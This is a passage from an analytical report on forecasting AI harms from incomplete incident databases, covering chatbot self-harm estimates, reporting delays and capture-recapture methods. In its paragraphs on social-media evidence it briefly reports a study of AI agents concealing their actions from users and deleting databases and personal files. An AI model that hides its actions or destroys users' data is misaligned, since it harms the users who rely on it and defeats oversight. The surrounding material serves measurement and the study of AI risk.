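| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

Two composite entries, each bundling many cases together, account for almost all of the large increase in AIID's instances of harm. A language model estimated how many instances each entry described. A report of one suicide counted as one, but three of the twelve entries for 2025 were composites. Of the two that account for the increase, one was based on an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared to promote harms such as suicide, and the other on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

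OpenAI's figure describes people in distress rather than people harmed by a chatbot. Its publication helped raise the apparent harm for 2025 by a factor of thousands. Without that disclosure, chatbots would have appeared much less harmful.

The other AIID entries for 2025 were six cases involving individuals and three reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave bad answers. In AIM, most of the 77 matches were duplicates or composites. After removing these, the researchers were left with one suicide in 2024 and three cases in 2025 that harmed four people.

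### The estimate of millions

There is no public count of harmful conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built their estimate from other figures. They estimated that the United States had about 34 million weekly chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI has reported that around 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to 243 million people gives about 365,000 such conversations a week.

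OpenAI had also published test results showing how often its models responded badly to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers used these results to set the rate of bad responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as newer models replaced older ones. Adding up the monthly estimates gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

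The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Users of every chatbot raise suicide as often as ChatGPT's users do, and the other chatbots respond as well or as badly. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, and ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years.
- ChatGPT's users stay on the default model, although they can choose others.
- OpenAI's test results reflect real conversations. The tests used challenging ones, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations may be lower, but some models also get worse as a conversation goes on.
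- User numbers grow in a straight line between the dates for which figures exist.
- One user has one relevant conversation a week. Some people have more, and a long conversation can count in several weeks.

The figure of 243 million users is about 70% of the American population, presumably because people who use several chatbots are counted more than once. The totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two, the same margin the researchers allowed for harm. Even with that margin, their model gave a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen or stayed level, and a 10% chance that harm per conversation had risen. The remaining 32% was for trends too weak to classify.

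Dividing the three cleaned AIM cases by 4 million would not show that the databases miss nearly everything, because the two figures count different things. Most of the individual cases in the databases involve a death, an injury or a lawsuit, while the estimate counts bad replies, many of which may have led to no injury. AIM could therefore contain a large share of the deaths even if it contains almost none of the conversations.

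### Will recorded incidents double next year?

If a platform had asked at the end of 2024, "Will recorded incidents of chatbots encouraging self-harm at least double in 2025?", the question would have resolved YES on either database, even after cleaning. But the researchers estimate that the number of harmful conversations did not double and that each conversation became much safer. A forecaster who correctly predicted better safeguards could have lost points for answering NO.

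Use tripled while the harmful share of conversations fell by 44%, so the number of harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold. For the recorded count to double, the proportion of these conversations that reached the database had to rise by only 20%, an increase that a few more journalists covering the story could produce.

Yearly totals also hide changes within a year. The researchers' figures put harmful conversations at about 31,000 a week in January 2024, well over 100,000 in July 2025, and about 29,000 by December 2025, when the newer models were in place. If use and the 8% failure rate stayed at their December levels, 2026 would have about 1.5 million harmful conversations, less than half the 2025 total. The databases could still show an increase in 2026 as families file lawsuits over earlier conversations. AIM especially could, because it may enter each lawsuit as a new event.

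Exposure matters just as much where the records are better. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 incidents involving automated driving systems in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, a 1.9-fold increase. A forecasting question on whether incidents would double would have narrowly resolved NO. But they estimate that the vehicles drove 3.3 times as far in 2025, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. NHTSA narrowed its reporting rules in June 2025, which may explain part of that fall.

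### Attention and under-reporting

Media attention can raise or lower the number of reported incidents. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out that public interest in AI leads to more incident reports at the same time as use is growing. But as AI becomes routine, each incident becomes less newsworthy and so less likely to be reported. They suspect that the growth in under-reporting is by far the stronger effect.

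By their figures, AIID's incidents involving generative or other advanced AI roughly doubled from 2023 to 2025, while companies' spending on access to advanced models grew 25-fold. Incidents per dollar therefore fell by 91%. The fall could mean that AI became much more reliable, or that its reliability did not change and the share of incidents reaching AIID dropped by 91%. Companies' spending is also a poor denominator because most of the incidents involve consumers.

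Trout and colleagues combined AIID with lawsuits and companies' own disclosures to depend less on any one source. Their index of incidents grew by roughly 100% a year, while an index of AI use grew by about 350%. The ratio of incidents to use fell in all but one of the 45 versions they calculated with one or two sources left out. This is decent evidence that recorded incidents are growing more slowly than use, but weaker evidence about actual harm, because the index covers only three years and all its sources omit failures that companies keep quiet.

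Media attention also shifts between subjects. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which analyses AIM's data, sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share, some come and go, and others decline. A theme's share could shrink because editors lost interest in it, even though it was as harmful as before, or because other themes grew faster.

Harms to children show how this affects what people believe about AI. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from a third database called AIAAIC and only 47 from AIID. The most common type of harm to individual children was sexualisation, such as fake nude images of classmates, with 316 cases, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. The researchers warn against concluding that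 sexualisation is actually more common. A fake image circulating at a school can lead to a police investigation and a news story, whereas a child who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot may never produce a reportable event.

Social media can reveal incidents involving AI agents that the news misses. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems acting against their users' wishes or concealing what they did. They used a language model to score the posts for credibility and, after removing duplicates, had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. AIID contained only a small fraction of these incidents.

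Some of that gap comes from AIID's rules rather than poor coverage, because its editors leave out errors without meaningful consequences. Three quarters of the 698 incidents received the lowest qualifying score, which could mean that the behaviour was minor or the evidence partial. But the collection also included cases in which agents deleted databases and years of personal files, and AIID exists to record that kind of harm.

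The monthly count on X rose from 65 to 319, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts flagged by a looser first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of the subject doesn't fully explain the increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that it could reflect wider use of agents or a greater willingness to post good evidence, as well as worse behaviour. The count also leaves out professionals whose employers forbid them to share transcripts.

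### What the databases are good for

Mengesha and colleagues defend the databases as a lower bound on harm, because the real total can't be smaller than the number of genuine cases on record. They concede that AIM counts some incidents more than once, but argue that its total is still probably too low because so many harms go unrecorded.

This is convincing for most harms but less so for deaths, which are probably under-reported less and falsely attributed to AI more often. When Tuovinen searched AIID, AIAAIC and AIM for fatal or near-fatal incidents, the largest group was robots, with more than 50. Many of these involved no AI control, since industrial robots usually follow fixed programs and surgeons operate surgical robots remotely. Well over 30 incidents were fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles, mostly Teslas, and in many of them it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. Adding up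 the entries could therefore overstate the number of deaths involving AI, at least among those that reached the news.

The reliability of the lower bound therefore depends on how carefully the entries have been checked. In the self-harm case, a forecaster who used AIID's 2025 total without checking it would have a "minimum" of 10,014 harms, most of them from two composite entries. The cleaned AIM figure of four people harmed is much safer to rely on.

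Comparing one year with another removes some of the bias. If a database always captures 5% of incidents, its count will double when the real number doubles. But the captured share is unlikely to stay the same over several years, given the changes in media attention and in AIM's methods.

The databases are also useful for their details of individual cases. An AIID entry names the system, its developer, whoever was using it and the people harmed, and links to the sources. These details can show a question writer that a draft question is too narrow. For example, a search for teenagers' suicides involving chatbots might find few exact matches but many cases involving adults or suicide attempts.

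One well-documented case is enough to answer a question about whether something has ever happened, even if many others are missing. When a question asks whether a count reached some threshold, a checked lower bound can resolve it YES but not NO. AIM's cleaned cases involve four people, which would be enough to resolve YES a question about whether chatbots contributed to harming at least three people in 2025, if the question accepted allegations as evidence. The same cases couldn't show whether the true number was below ten.

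## Modelling occurrence, detection and attribution separately

Because the records are so incomplete, a forecaster needs to estimate both how likely a harm is and how likely the records are to show it. The forecaster can then combine the two estimates, using basic probability theory, to forecast how the question will resolve. The inputs in the worked examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

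### Two routes to YES

A question about an AI harm can resolve YES because the harm happened and the record shows it, or because the record shows a harm that never happened. If O stands for occurrence, r for the recording probability and f for the chance of false attribution when nothing happened, the chance of a YES is the sum of the two routes:

P(YES) = P(O) × r + P(not O) × f

The recording probability is a product of three chances, each of which assumes that the event has passed the steps before it:

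r = P(detection, given occurrence) × P(attribution, given detection) × P(disclosure in time, given attribution)

Suppose a forecasting question is whether an AI agent will disrupt a hospital's computer system this year, and the chance that this happens is 0.30. If it does, there is a 0.8 chance that the hospital notices, a 0.5 chance that its investigators then trace the fault to the agent, and a 0.7 chance that they publish that finding before the question resolves. Multiplying the last three probabilities gives r = 0.28. If no agent disrupts a hospital, there is still a 0.02 chance that a news report wrongly blames one for an ordinary fault.

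P(YES) = 0.30 × 0.28 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.084 + 0.014 = 0.098

A forecaster who correctly puts the risk at 30% should therefore forecast about 10%.

The formula leaves out one unlikely case, in which the record omits a real event but contains a false one. Including it would raise the forecast only to about 10.2%. Classification errors, such as filing an ADS crash as Level 2, lower r for one question and raise f for another.

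### What a NO leaves open

The same inputs show how much a forecaster should learn from the resolution. In 1,000 imagined years like this one, the outcomes would on average be:

| | Resolves YES | Resolves NO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent disrupted a hospital | 84 | 216 | 300 |
| No agent did | 14 | 686 | 700 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The event happened in 216 of the 902 years that resolve NO, so a NO lowers its probability only from 30% to 24%. A YES is much stronger evidence, but 14 of the 98 YES resolutions are false, so after a YES there is still a 14% chance that the event did not happen.

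Forecasting archives can obscure the difference between what happened and what was reported. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. It required credible reports that the attack made substantial use of AI, that a state was behind it and that it disrupted operations. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and the archive labels the YES outcome "Did not happen". That label is accurate about the reports, but an attack could have met all three conditions without anyone establishing that the attacker used AI.

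Rearranging the formula gives the chance of an attack implied by the 4% forecast:

P(O) = (P(YES) − f) / (r − f)

With f at 0.005, the answer depends heavily on r:

| Assumed r | Implied chance of an attack | Chance after the NO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 37% | 35% |
| 0.28 | 13% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 7% | 4% |

Two forecasters could both have given 4% even if one believed that states often use AI in disruptive attacks and the other believed that they rarely do. Their disagreement would appear only if they stated their values of r.

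### False alarms and rare events

Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests, where r is the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive) and f is its false-positive rate. The rearranged formula is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that it gives a meaningless negative answer when the share of positive tests is below the false-positive rate. A forecaster would get such an answer by assuming f = 0.02 for a type of question that resolves YES only 1% of the time. Either the assumed f is too high, or the sample of past questions is too small to be reliable.

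*Catching One in Five* (2026) applies the estimator to an automated judge that looks for faults in AI agents' conversations and catches about a fifth of the patterns it should. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's false-alarm rate. This range is only a rough illustration, because the researchers measured the judge's sensitivity by type of fault rather than by conversational turn. They conclude more firmly that when a judge this weak finds almost no faults, its result is almost no evidence about the true rate.

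For rare events, f matters more than r. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) simulates medical testing and finds that false positives account for most of the gap between the observed and true rates when a disease is very rare. Suppose an AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening this year, r is still 0.28 and f is still 0.02. True records then contribute 0.0028 to P(YES) and false records contribute 0.0198, so about 88% of YES resolutions would be wrong.

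*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) suggests giving everyone who tests positive an independent second test, which would remove almost all the false positives. A question writer could similarly require a second, independent source. If that source confirms nine in ten true records and one in ten false ones, the chance that a YES is correct rises from 12% to 56%. Investigators would probably examine a real disaster closely enough to keep f well below 0.02, but a forecaster should still estimate f as carefully as r.

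### From one event to many

Several incidents can happen in a year, so forecasters often need a probability for each possible number of incidents. They usually start with the Poisson distribution, which gives these probabilities when incidents happen independently at a constant average rate. If an AI system causes an average of two incidents a year, the probability of none in a given year is e⁻², or about 0.14, and the probability of at least one is about 0.86.

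Suppose that each incident independently has a 0.28 chance of reaching the record, which statisticians call thinning. The number of recorded incidents then also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 2 × 0.28 = 0.56. The chance of at least one recorded incident is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁵⁶, or 0.43. If a question is about whether any incident will happen, the true answer therefore has an 86% chance of being YES, but the answer based on the record has only a 43% chance.

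The gap between the probability that incidents happen and the probability that they are recorded depends on how common the incidents are and on the question's threshold. With a mean of ten incidents a year, at least one would be recorded in 94% of years, so poor recording would hardly affect a question about whether any will happen. But if the threshold is five, the chance that at least five happen is 97%, while the chance that at least five are recorded is only 15%.

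Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, used thinning to estimate how many tuberculosis cases were missing from Brazil's records. In their model, the number of unrecorded cases follows its own Poisson distribution. In the AI example, the mean number of unrecorded incidents is 2 × 0.72 = 1.44, so when no incidents are recorded, there is a 76% chance that at least one occurred.

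If the forecaster already knows the true rate and r, the expected number of hidden incidents is 1.44 whether the record shows none or three, because recorded incidents give no information about how many are hidden. In practice the rate is uncertain, so three recorded incidents would be a good reason to raise the estimate of the rate, and with it the estimate of how many incidents are hidden.

### Why a doubled count is ambiguous

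Suppose the average number of recorded incidents doubles from 0.56 to 1.12 a year. Very different changes in the world could have caused this:

| | Mean incidents | r | Mean recorded | Mean unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| Twice as many incidents | 4 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 2.88 |
| Recording twice as good | 2 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Fewer incidents, much better recording | 1.4 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.28 |

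Incidents doubled in one of the last three rows and fell by 30% in another, yet all three rows produce exactly the same distribution of recorded incidents. No one could tell from even a thousand years of counts which row was true. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The count depends only on the product of the incident rate and r, and Stoner and colleagues note that all combinations with the same product fit the data equally well.

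Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, point out that without further assumptions, the counts are always consistent with every event having been recorded. They also simulated data in which one known variable affected how often events happened and another affected how often people reported them, to test whether this information could separate the two rates. With 50 observations, they could not reliably tell whether the second variable made reporting more or less likely, however strong its effect.

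Chance variation can also mislead a forecaster who looks at single years. In the "before" row, if the record contains one incident this year and nothing changes, there is an 11% chance that it contains two or more next year.

AI companies' own figures are just as ambiguous, because companies find more violations when they monitor more closely and, as Trout and colleagues warn, the criteria for detecting and reporting violations may change over time.

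Separating the parameters requires outside information. The World Health Organization had used separate studies to estimate that Brazil's system detected 91% of tuberculosis cases in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014. No comparable estimates exist for most AI incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues believe their collection of incidents from X is almost certainly an undercount, but say nobody can determine by how much without developers' internal monitoring data. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) explains that duplicate reports of the same incident can sometimes help, because they show how often people report an incident once it has occurred.

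### Events that are still on their way

The 0.7 chance of timely disclosure in the hospital example combines the chance that the facts ever come out with the chance that, if they do, they come out soon enough. A forecaster needs a model of the reporting delay to separate the two. In the simplest model, delays follow an exponential distribution, so an unreported event has the same chance of coming out next month however long ago it happened.

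Suppose that incidents are spread evenly over a year, that all of them eventually come out, and that the average delay is six months. An incident that happened s months ago is then visible with probability 1 − e^(−s/6). One from mid-January has an 85% chance of being public by the end of December, while one from mid-December has only an 8% chance. Averaging over the year gives the bottom row of this table:

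| When the incident happened | Visible at year's end | Six months later | Twelve months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| April to June | 71% | 89% | 96% |
| July to September | 52% | 82% | 94% |
| October to December | 21% | 71% | 89% |
| Whole year | 57% | 84% | 94% |

At year's end, 43% of the incidents are still missing from the record. A chart drawn that day would also show recorded incidents falling by about 75% from the first quarter to the last, although the true rate never changed.

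Waiting six months to resolve a question can noticeably change the forecast. If 83% of attributed hospital disruptions eventually become public, and the platform resolves the question six months after the year ends, the chance of disclosure in time is 0.83 × 0.84, or about 0.7 as before. If the platform instead resolves it at year's end, that chance falls to 0.47, r falls from 0.28 to 0.19, and P(YES) falls from 9.8% to about 7%.

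Epidemiologists and insurers have long modelled reporting delays. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) arranges events in a grid, with a row for each period in which they happened and a column for each length of delay. The most recent rows are incomplete, and the missing corner is called the run-off triangle. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) predicts the insurance equivalent, the number of accidents that customers have had but not yet claimed for. For an open forecasting question, events that have happened but not yet been reported can matter more than any that happen in its last few weeks.

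The delay is hard to estimate from a recent record because the record contains only delays that have already ended. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns that ignoring this effect, called right truncation, can make the average delay look too short. In the example above, someone who averaged the delays of all incidents visible at year's end would get 2.9 months instead of six, and would therefore expect far fewer late reports than were still to come.

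In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days across 75 AIID incidents involving automated cars, which is close to the six months assumed here. The figure may overstate the delay before an incident first becomes public, because it seems to include later articles about incidents already in the news. Delays also vary by subject, with a median of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021.

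The exponential model did not fit the car incidents well. Abraham and colleagues preferred a log-normal distribution, in which most delays are short but a few are extremely long. Their fitted values imply a median delay of only about 17 days. On that basis, 77% of a year's incidents would be visible at year's end and 88% six months later, a gain of 11 percentage points, compared with 27 in the exponential model. If delays follow this distribution, a short wait recovers much less of what is missing, because most of the remaining incidents could take years to come out.

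### When the steps move together

Multiplying 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 is correct only if each number already assumes that the event has passed the earlier steps. Using the average for all events instead can give the wrong answer, because severe events tend to pass every step more easily. Suppose that half of all hospital disruptions are severe and half are minor:

| | Detection | Attribution | Timely disclosure | r |
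|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Minor | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The averages for the three steps are the same as before, but the average r is 0.37 rather than 0.28. The events that hospitals detect are disproportionately severe, so investigators can attribute 56% of them rather than 50%. The ones they attribute are more severe still, which raises the chance of timely disclosure to 84%. Multiplying these conditional figures gives the correct average r, and P(YES) rises from 9.8% to 12.6%.

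Severity also affects how a NO resolution changes the probability that a disruption happened. Assuming at most one event, the probability before resolution is 15% for a severe disruption and 15% for a minor one. After a NO, the probability of a severe disruption falls to about 5%, while that of a minor one rises slightly to 16%. Bosse and colleagues similarly observe that silence is good evidence against prominent events but poor evidence against obscure ones.

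The most serious events can lead to long investigations, litigation and official secrecy, which delay attribution and disclosure. The Pentagon, for example, had still not published its findings on the Minab strike nine months later. For a question that requires an official finding, a severe event may therefore be likely to be detected but unlikely to be attributed in time.

Recording can also rise or fall for all events together. A new reporting law, a change of editors at a database or a court ruling on confidentiality affects every incident in the same year. Suppose a legislature is equally likely to pass or reject a disclosure law, and r will be 0.46 if it passes and 0.10 if it doesn't. The average is still 0.28, but the chance that the record shows at least one incident, with a true mean of two, is now:

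½ × (1 − e⁻⁰·⁹²) + ½ × (1 − e⁻⁰·²⁰) = ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.18 = 0.39

This is lower than the 0.43 from a fixed r, because the extra incidents recorded under the law often fall in years that already had one. For the same reason, the chance of at least three recorded incidents in a year rises from 1.9% to 3.4%. A forecaster who uses only the average r will therefore be too confident about any count, and one who expects a decision on the law should update sharply when it comes.

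### The assumptions that fail most often

A constant r is probably the least realistic assumption. NHTSA's change of thresholds in June 2025 abruptly altered the chance that a minor crash would be recorded. Media attention can have a similar effect without any change in the rules. Abraham and colleagues compared AIID's automated-car incidents with the collision reports that companies testing such cars must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. The monthly correlation between the two was only 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it to 0.20, which still wasn't statistically significant.

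After Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, its collisions in the state's records fell to almost zero, but AIID's measure rose because of the press coverage. A forecaster with only the news-based record could have concluded that driverless cars were becoming more dangerous when many of them had just left the road. AIID also includes near misses and incidents outside California, so the weak correlation between the two sources doesn't directly measure how much r varied. It is still a good reason not to assume that a database captures the same share of events every month.

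It is also unrealistic to treat the steps as independent, since the same company often controls detection, the first judgement of cause and disclosure. A company that wants to avoid bad publicity may both monitor less closely and redact more. A forecaster who assumes independence and uses industry averages for each step will therefore set r too low for open companies and too high for secretive ones.

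The Poisson assumption has more support. When Abraham and colleagues counted the car incidents by the month in which they happened, the variance was 1.2 times the mean, close to the ratio of 1.0 in a Poisson distribution. When they counted by report date, the variance was at least 12 times the mean. Incidents may therefore happen fairly independently even though reports of them arrive in bursts. But incomplete recording also hides clustering. If each incident independently has a 28% chance of reaching the database, a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.2 among recorded incidents implies a ratio of about 1.7 among all incidents.

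The formula also assumes that a question resolves NO when the record is blank. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models identify information relevant to a forecast, reviews 50 questions that its researchers could not resolve. In 32% of them, nobody could reliably observe the event or establish that it had not happened. Another 18% had a timing problem, such as official data that came out after the window had closed. If a platform annuls one in ten of the questions with blank records in the hospital example, the chance of a YES among the questions it scores rises from 9.8% to 10.8%. The effect would be much larger if platforms usually annulled questions when data were missing.

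### Do the extra parameters only add guesswork?

A forecaster might object that nobody knows r or f, so the model replaces one guess with five. A direct forecast of P(YES) would be simpler and might already allow for poor recording. This objection has some merit, because multiplying guesses can compound their errors. If a forecaster overestimates each of the three steps by 20%, r comes out at 0.48 instead of 0.28 and P(YES) at 16% instead of 10%.

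Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls a related mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method put his chance at 25%, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky argues that people who list stages tend to forget that success at one stage should raise their estimates for the next, overlook other routes to the outcome and choose probabilities near the middle, so a long enough list can make almost anything look unlikely.

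All three mistakes are easy to make with r. Severity makes the steps depend on each other, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 are the kind of moderate numbers that Yudkowsky distrusts. An event can also reach the record by other routes, such as a leak, a lawsuit or a journalist who matches a redacted report to a local death. If these give an event a 10% chance of reaching the record after the ordinary route has failed, r rises from 0.28 to 0.35. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimates of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he would like more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. His defence is reasonable, since the multiplication is valid when the inputs are right.

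Experiments give only limited guidance on when decomposition helps. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten quantities either directly or by multiplying simpler parts. For annual car accidents in the United States, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 93 and decomposed ones by a factor of 1.9. But for annual Argentine immigrants, decomposition increased the typical error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. Decomposition helped mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers, and they advise using it when people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole.

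Those were quantities rather than probabilities. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post that looks for direct tests of decomposition on yes-or-no forecasts, finds only weak evidence for or against it. More recently, Bosse and colleagues found that splitting questions into subquestions improved the Brier score of an AI forecaster, Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.141 to 0.132. The improvement is modest, and it may not come from multiplying probabilities, since subquestions can also help a forecaster find information.

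The better answer to the sceptic is that leaving r out doesn't remove the guess. A forecaster who takes a 30% risk of harm and enters 30% on the platform has assumed that r is 1 and f is 0, which is hard to defend for most AI incidents. Even a very uncertain r gives a more reasonable range:

| Assumption | P(YES) | Chance that the event happened, after a NO |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.10, f = 0.02 | 4% | 28% |
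| r = 0.28, f = 0.02 | 10% | 24% |
| r = 0.46, f = 0.02 | 15% | 19% |
| Perfect record | 30% | 0% |

The forecaster may not know which of the first three rows is closest to the truth, but the perfect record differs from each of them more than they differ from each other. Someone who has seen many similar questions resolve could reasonably forecast P(YES) directly from that experience, but they would still need r to estimate how often the harm happens.

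Separate parameters are most useful when there is good evidence for one of them. For example, if a question requires the NTSB to determine a probable cause within six months, a forecaster can set r close to zero based on the agency's usual timetable alone. The forecaster can then confidently forecast NO without estimating the other steps, such as how likely the crash is or how well the car records it.

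## Estimating how many incidents go unrecorded

An agency's timetable can be enough to show that r is close to zero, but for most questions a forecaster has to estimate how many events the record misses. This estimate needs a source besides the record itself, such as another list, a repeated search or a company's internal files. Waymo's comparison with human drivers already depends on NHTSA's estimate of how many crashes police never record.

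### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. The method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of incidents.

Suppose a federal list contains 60 crashes in which driver assistance was on, a list from press and court records contains 40, and 24 crashes are on both. The federal list therefore has 24 of the 40 crashes that the press and courts found, or 60%. If it has the same share of all such crashes, its 60 entries are 60% of the total:

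N = (60 × 40) / 24 = 100

The two lists contain 76 different crashes, so another 24 are on neither. The recording probability is 0.60 for a question resolved from the federal list, 0.40 for one resolved from press and court records, and 0.76 for one resolved from either. With lists this short, chance affects the estimate. A version of the formula that corrects for small counts gives 99 crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81 to 117.

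The estimate is too low when reporters work from the federal list. Suppose they use it to write about 20 crashes they would otherwise have missed. The press and court list grows to 60 and the overlap to 44, so the estimate falls to 60 × 60 / 44, or about 82. The lists still miss 24 crashes, but the formula now gives only about six. Because the reporters found the 20 extra crashes on the federal list, all 20 add to the overlap and make the federal list look more complete than it is.

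The same error can occur even if the reporters never look at the federal list, because severe crashes are more likely to reach both lists. Suppose 50 of the 100 crashes are severe, and 90% of them reach the federal list and 70% reach the press or courts. Of the 50 minor crashes, 30% reach the federal list and 10% reach the press or courts. The lists again have 60 and 40 entries, but the expected overlap is 33 and the estimate falls to 73. An analyst who knew the severity of each crash could apply the formula to the two groups separately and correctly estimate 50 in each.

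Poor matching, by contrast, usually raises the estimate. If an analyst misses four pairs of entries that describe the same crashes, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 120. Federal crash files omit names and exact dates, so Electrek had to do a lot of work to match redacted reports to local deaths.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) is a rare test of the method on AI systems. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents with parts of the logging system down, so about 7% of the agents' actions appeared in no log. A separate ledger kept the true count. Theodoro first compared the activity logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the session. The resulting 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical problems, and counting them as failures would lower the success rate from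 97% to 90%.

When Theodoro used only two activity logs that failed in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in just 10 of the 277 runs. The estimates averaged 54 actions too low in runs of about 330 actions. The output doesn't show when an estimate is bad. In one simulation, the logs became a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the end-of-session record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. These results are for agents' actions on one test system, but the same problem would affect lists of incidents.

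AIID and AIM would therefore be a poor pair of lists, since both depend heavily on the news and would miss the same unreported harms. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gets its largest block of entries from a single research site, and its creators warn that none of its counts estimates how often incidents happen. Insurance claims could be a better second list, because a business may claim for a loss that no journalist hears about. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared incident database from public and private policyholder data, but a forecaster would need access to individual cases to match them with those on the other list.

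Capture-recapture can still be informative where the records are poor. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that the main record of migrant deaths contains 53% to 72% of fatal incidents but 62% to 81% of the deaths, presumably because large shipwrecks are harder to miss. A question about the number of incidents therefore needs a different r from one about the number of victims. The researchers note that if the sources tend to record the same incidents, their estimate of the hidden total is too low.

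### Searching the same place repeatedly

Ecologists often want to know how many ponds contain a species that is easy to overlook. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, used repeated visits to separate ponds without the species from ponds where observers had missed it. If ψ is the share of sites that have the species and p is the chance of detecting it there on one visit, the chance that a site produces no detection in T visits is:

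ψ(1 − p)ᵀ + (1 − ψ)

The first term covers sites where every visit missed the species, and the second covers sites where it was absent. Sites with at least one detection provide the evidence about p, because their unsuccessful visits show how often observers miss the species when it is present.

Volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 wetlands in Maryland, or 34%, over an average of nearly nine visits to each. The model raised the estimate to 49%, with a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly have been between a quarter and three quarters.

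For AI incidents, the sites could be hospitals and the visits could be inspections of their computer logs. Suppose an AI agent has disrupted a hospital's systems, and each inspection has a 30% chance of finding evidence of it. Five inspections would all miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one finds it would be about 83%. If agents had disrupted 25 of 50 hospitals, inspecting each hospital five times would identify about 21 of the 25 on average.

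The model assumes that whether a site is occupied doesn't change between visits, that observers never record a species that isn't there, and that detections at different sites are independent. A hospital that deletes its logs after a month would violate the first assumption. MacKenzie and colleagues found in simulations that the estimates were reasonably accurate with at least five visits and at least a 30% chance of detection per visit. When detection was much less likely, the estimates sometimes showed nearly every site as occupied.

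Each visit must also be able to find incidents that earlier visits missed. Five searches of the same news archive don't count as five visits, because all of them will miss an incident if nobody wrote an article about it.

False detections can distort an estimate more than missed ones. In *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011) estimated that observers listening for pickerel frogs wrongly recorded them on 2.7% of visits to sites without any. At that rate, a site without the frogs would have a 42% chance of at least one false record after 20 visits. Allowing for these errors cut the estimated share of sites with the frogs by more than half.

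Miller and colleagues solved the problem by combining uncertain detections, such as a faint call, with certain ones, such as a captured frog. An analyst of AI incidents could similarly treat an unverified allegation as uncertain and an investigator's finding as close to certain. The certain cases would let the analyst estimate both f and r. In the frog simulations, keeping the uncertain detections and modelling the errors gave better estimates than the simpler approach of discarding them.

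### Filling in recent months

Reporting-delay correction, or nowcasting, uses past delays to estimate how many recent events have yet to appear. The table shows an invented database at the end of April.

| Month of incident | Public in the same month | One month later | Two months later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
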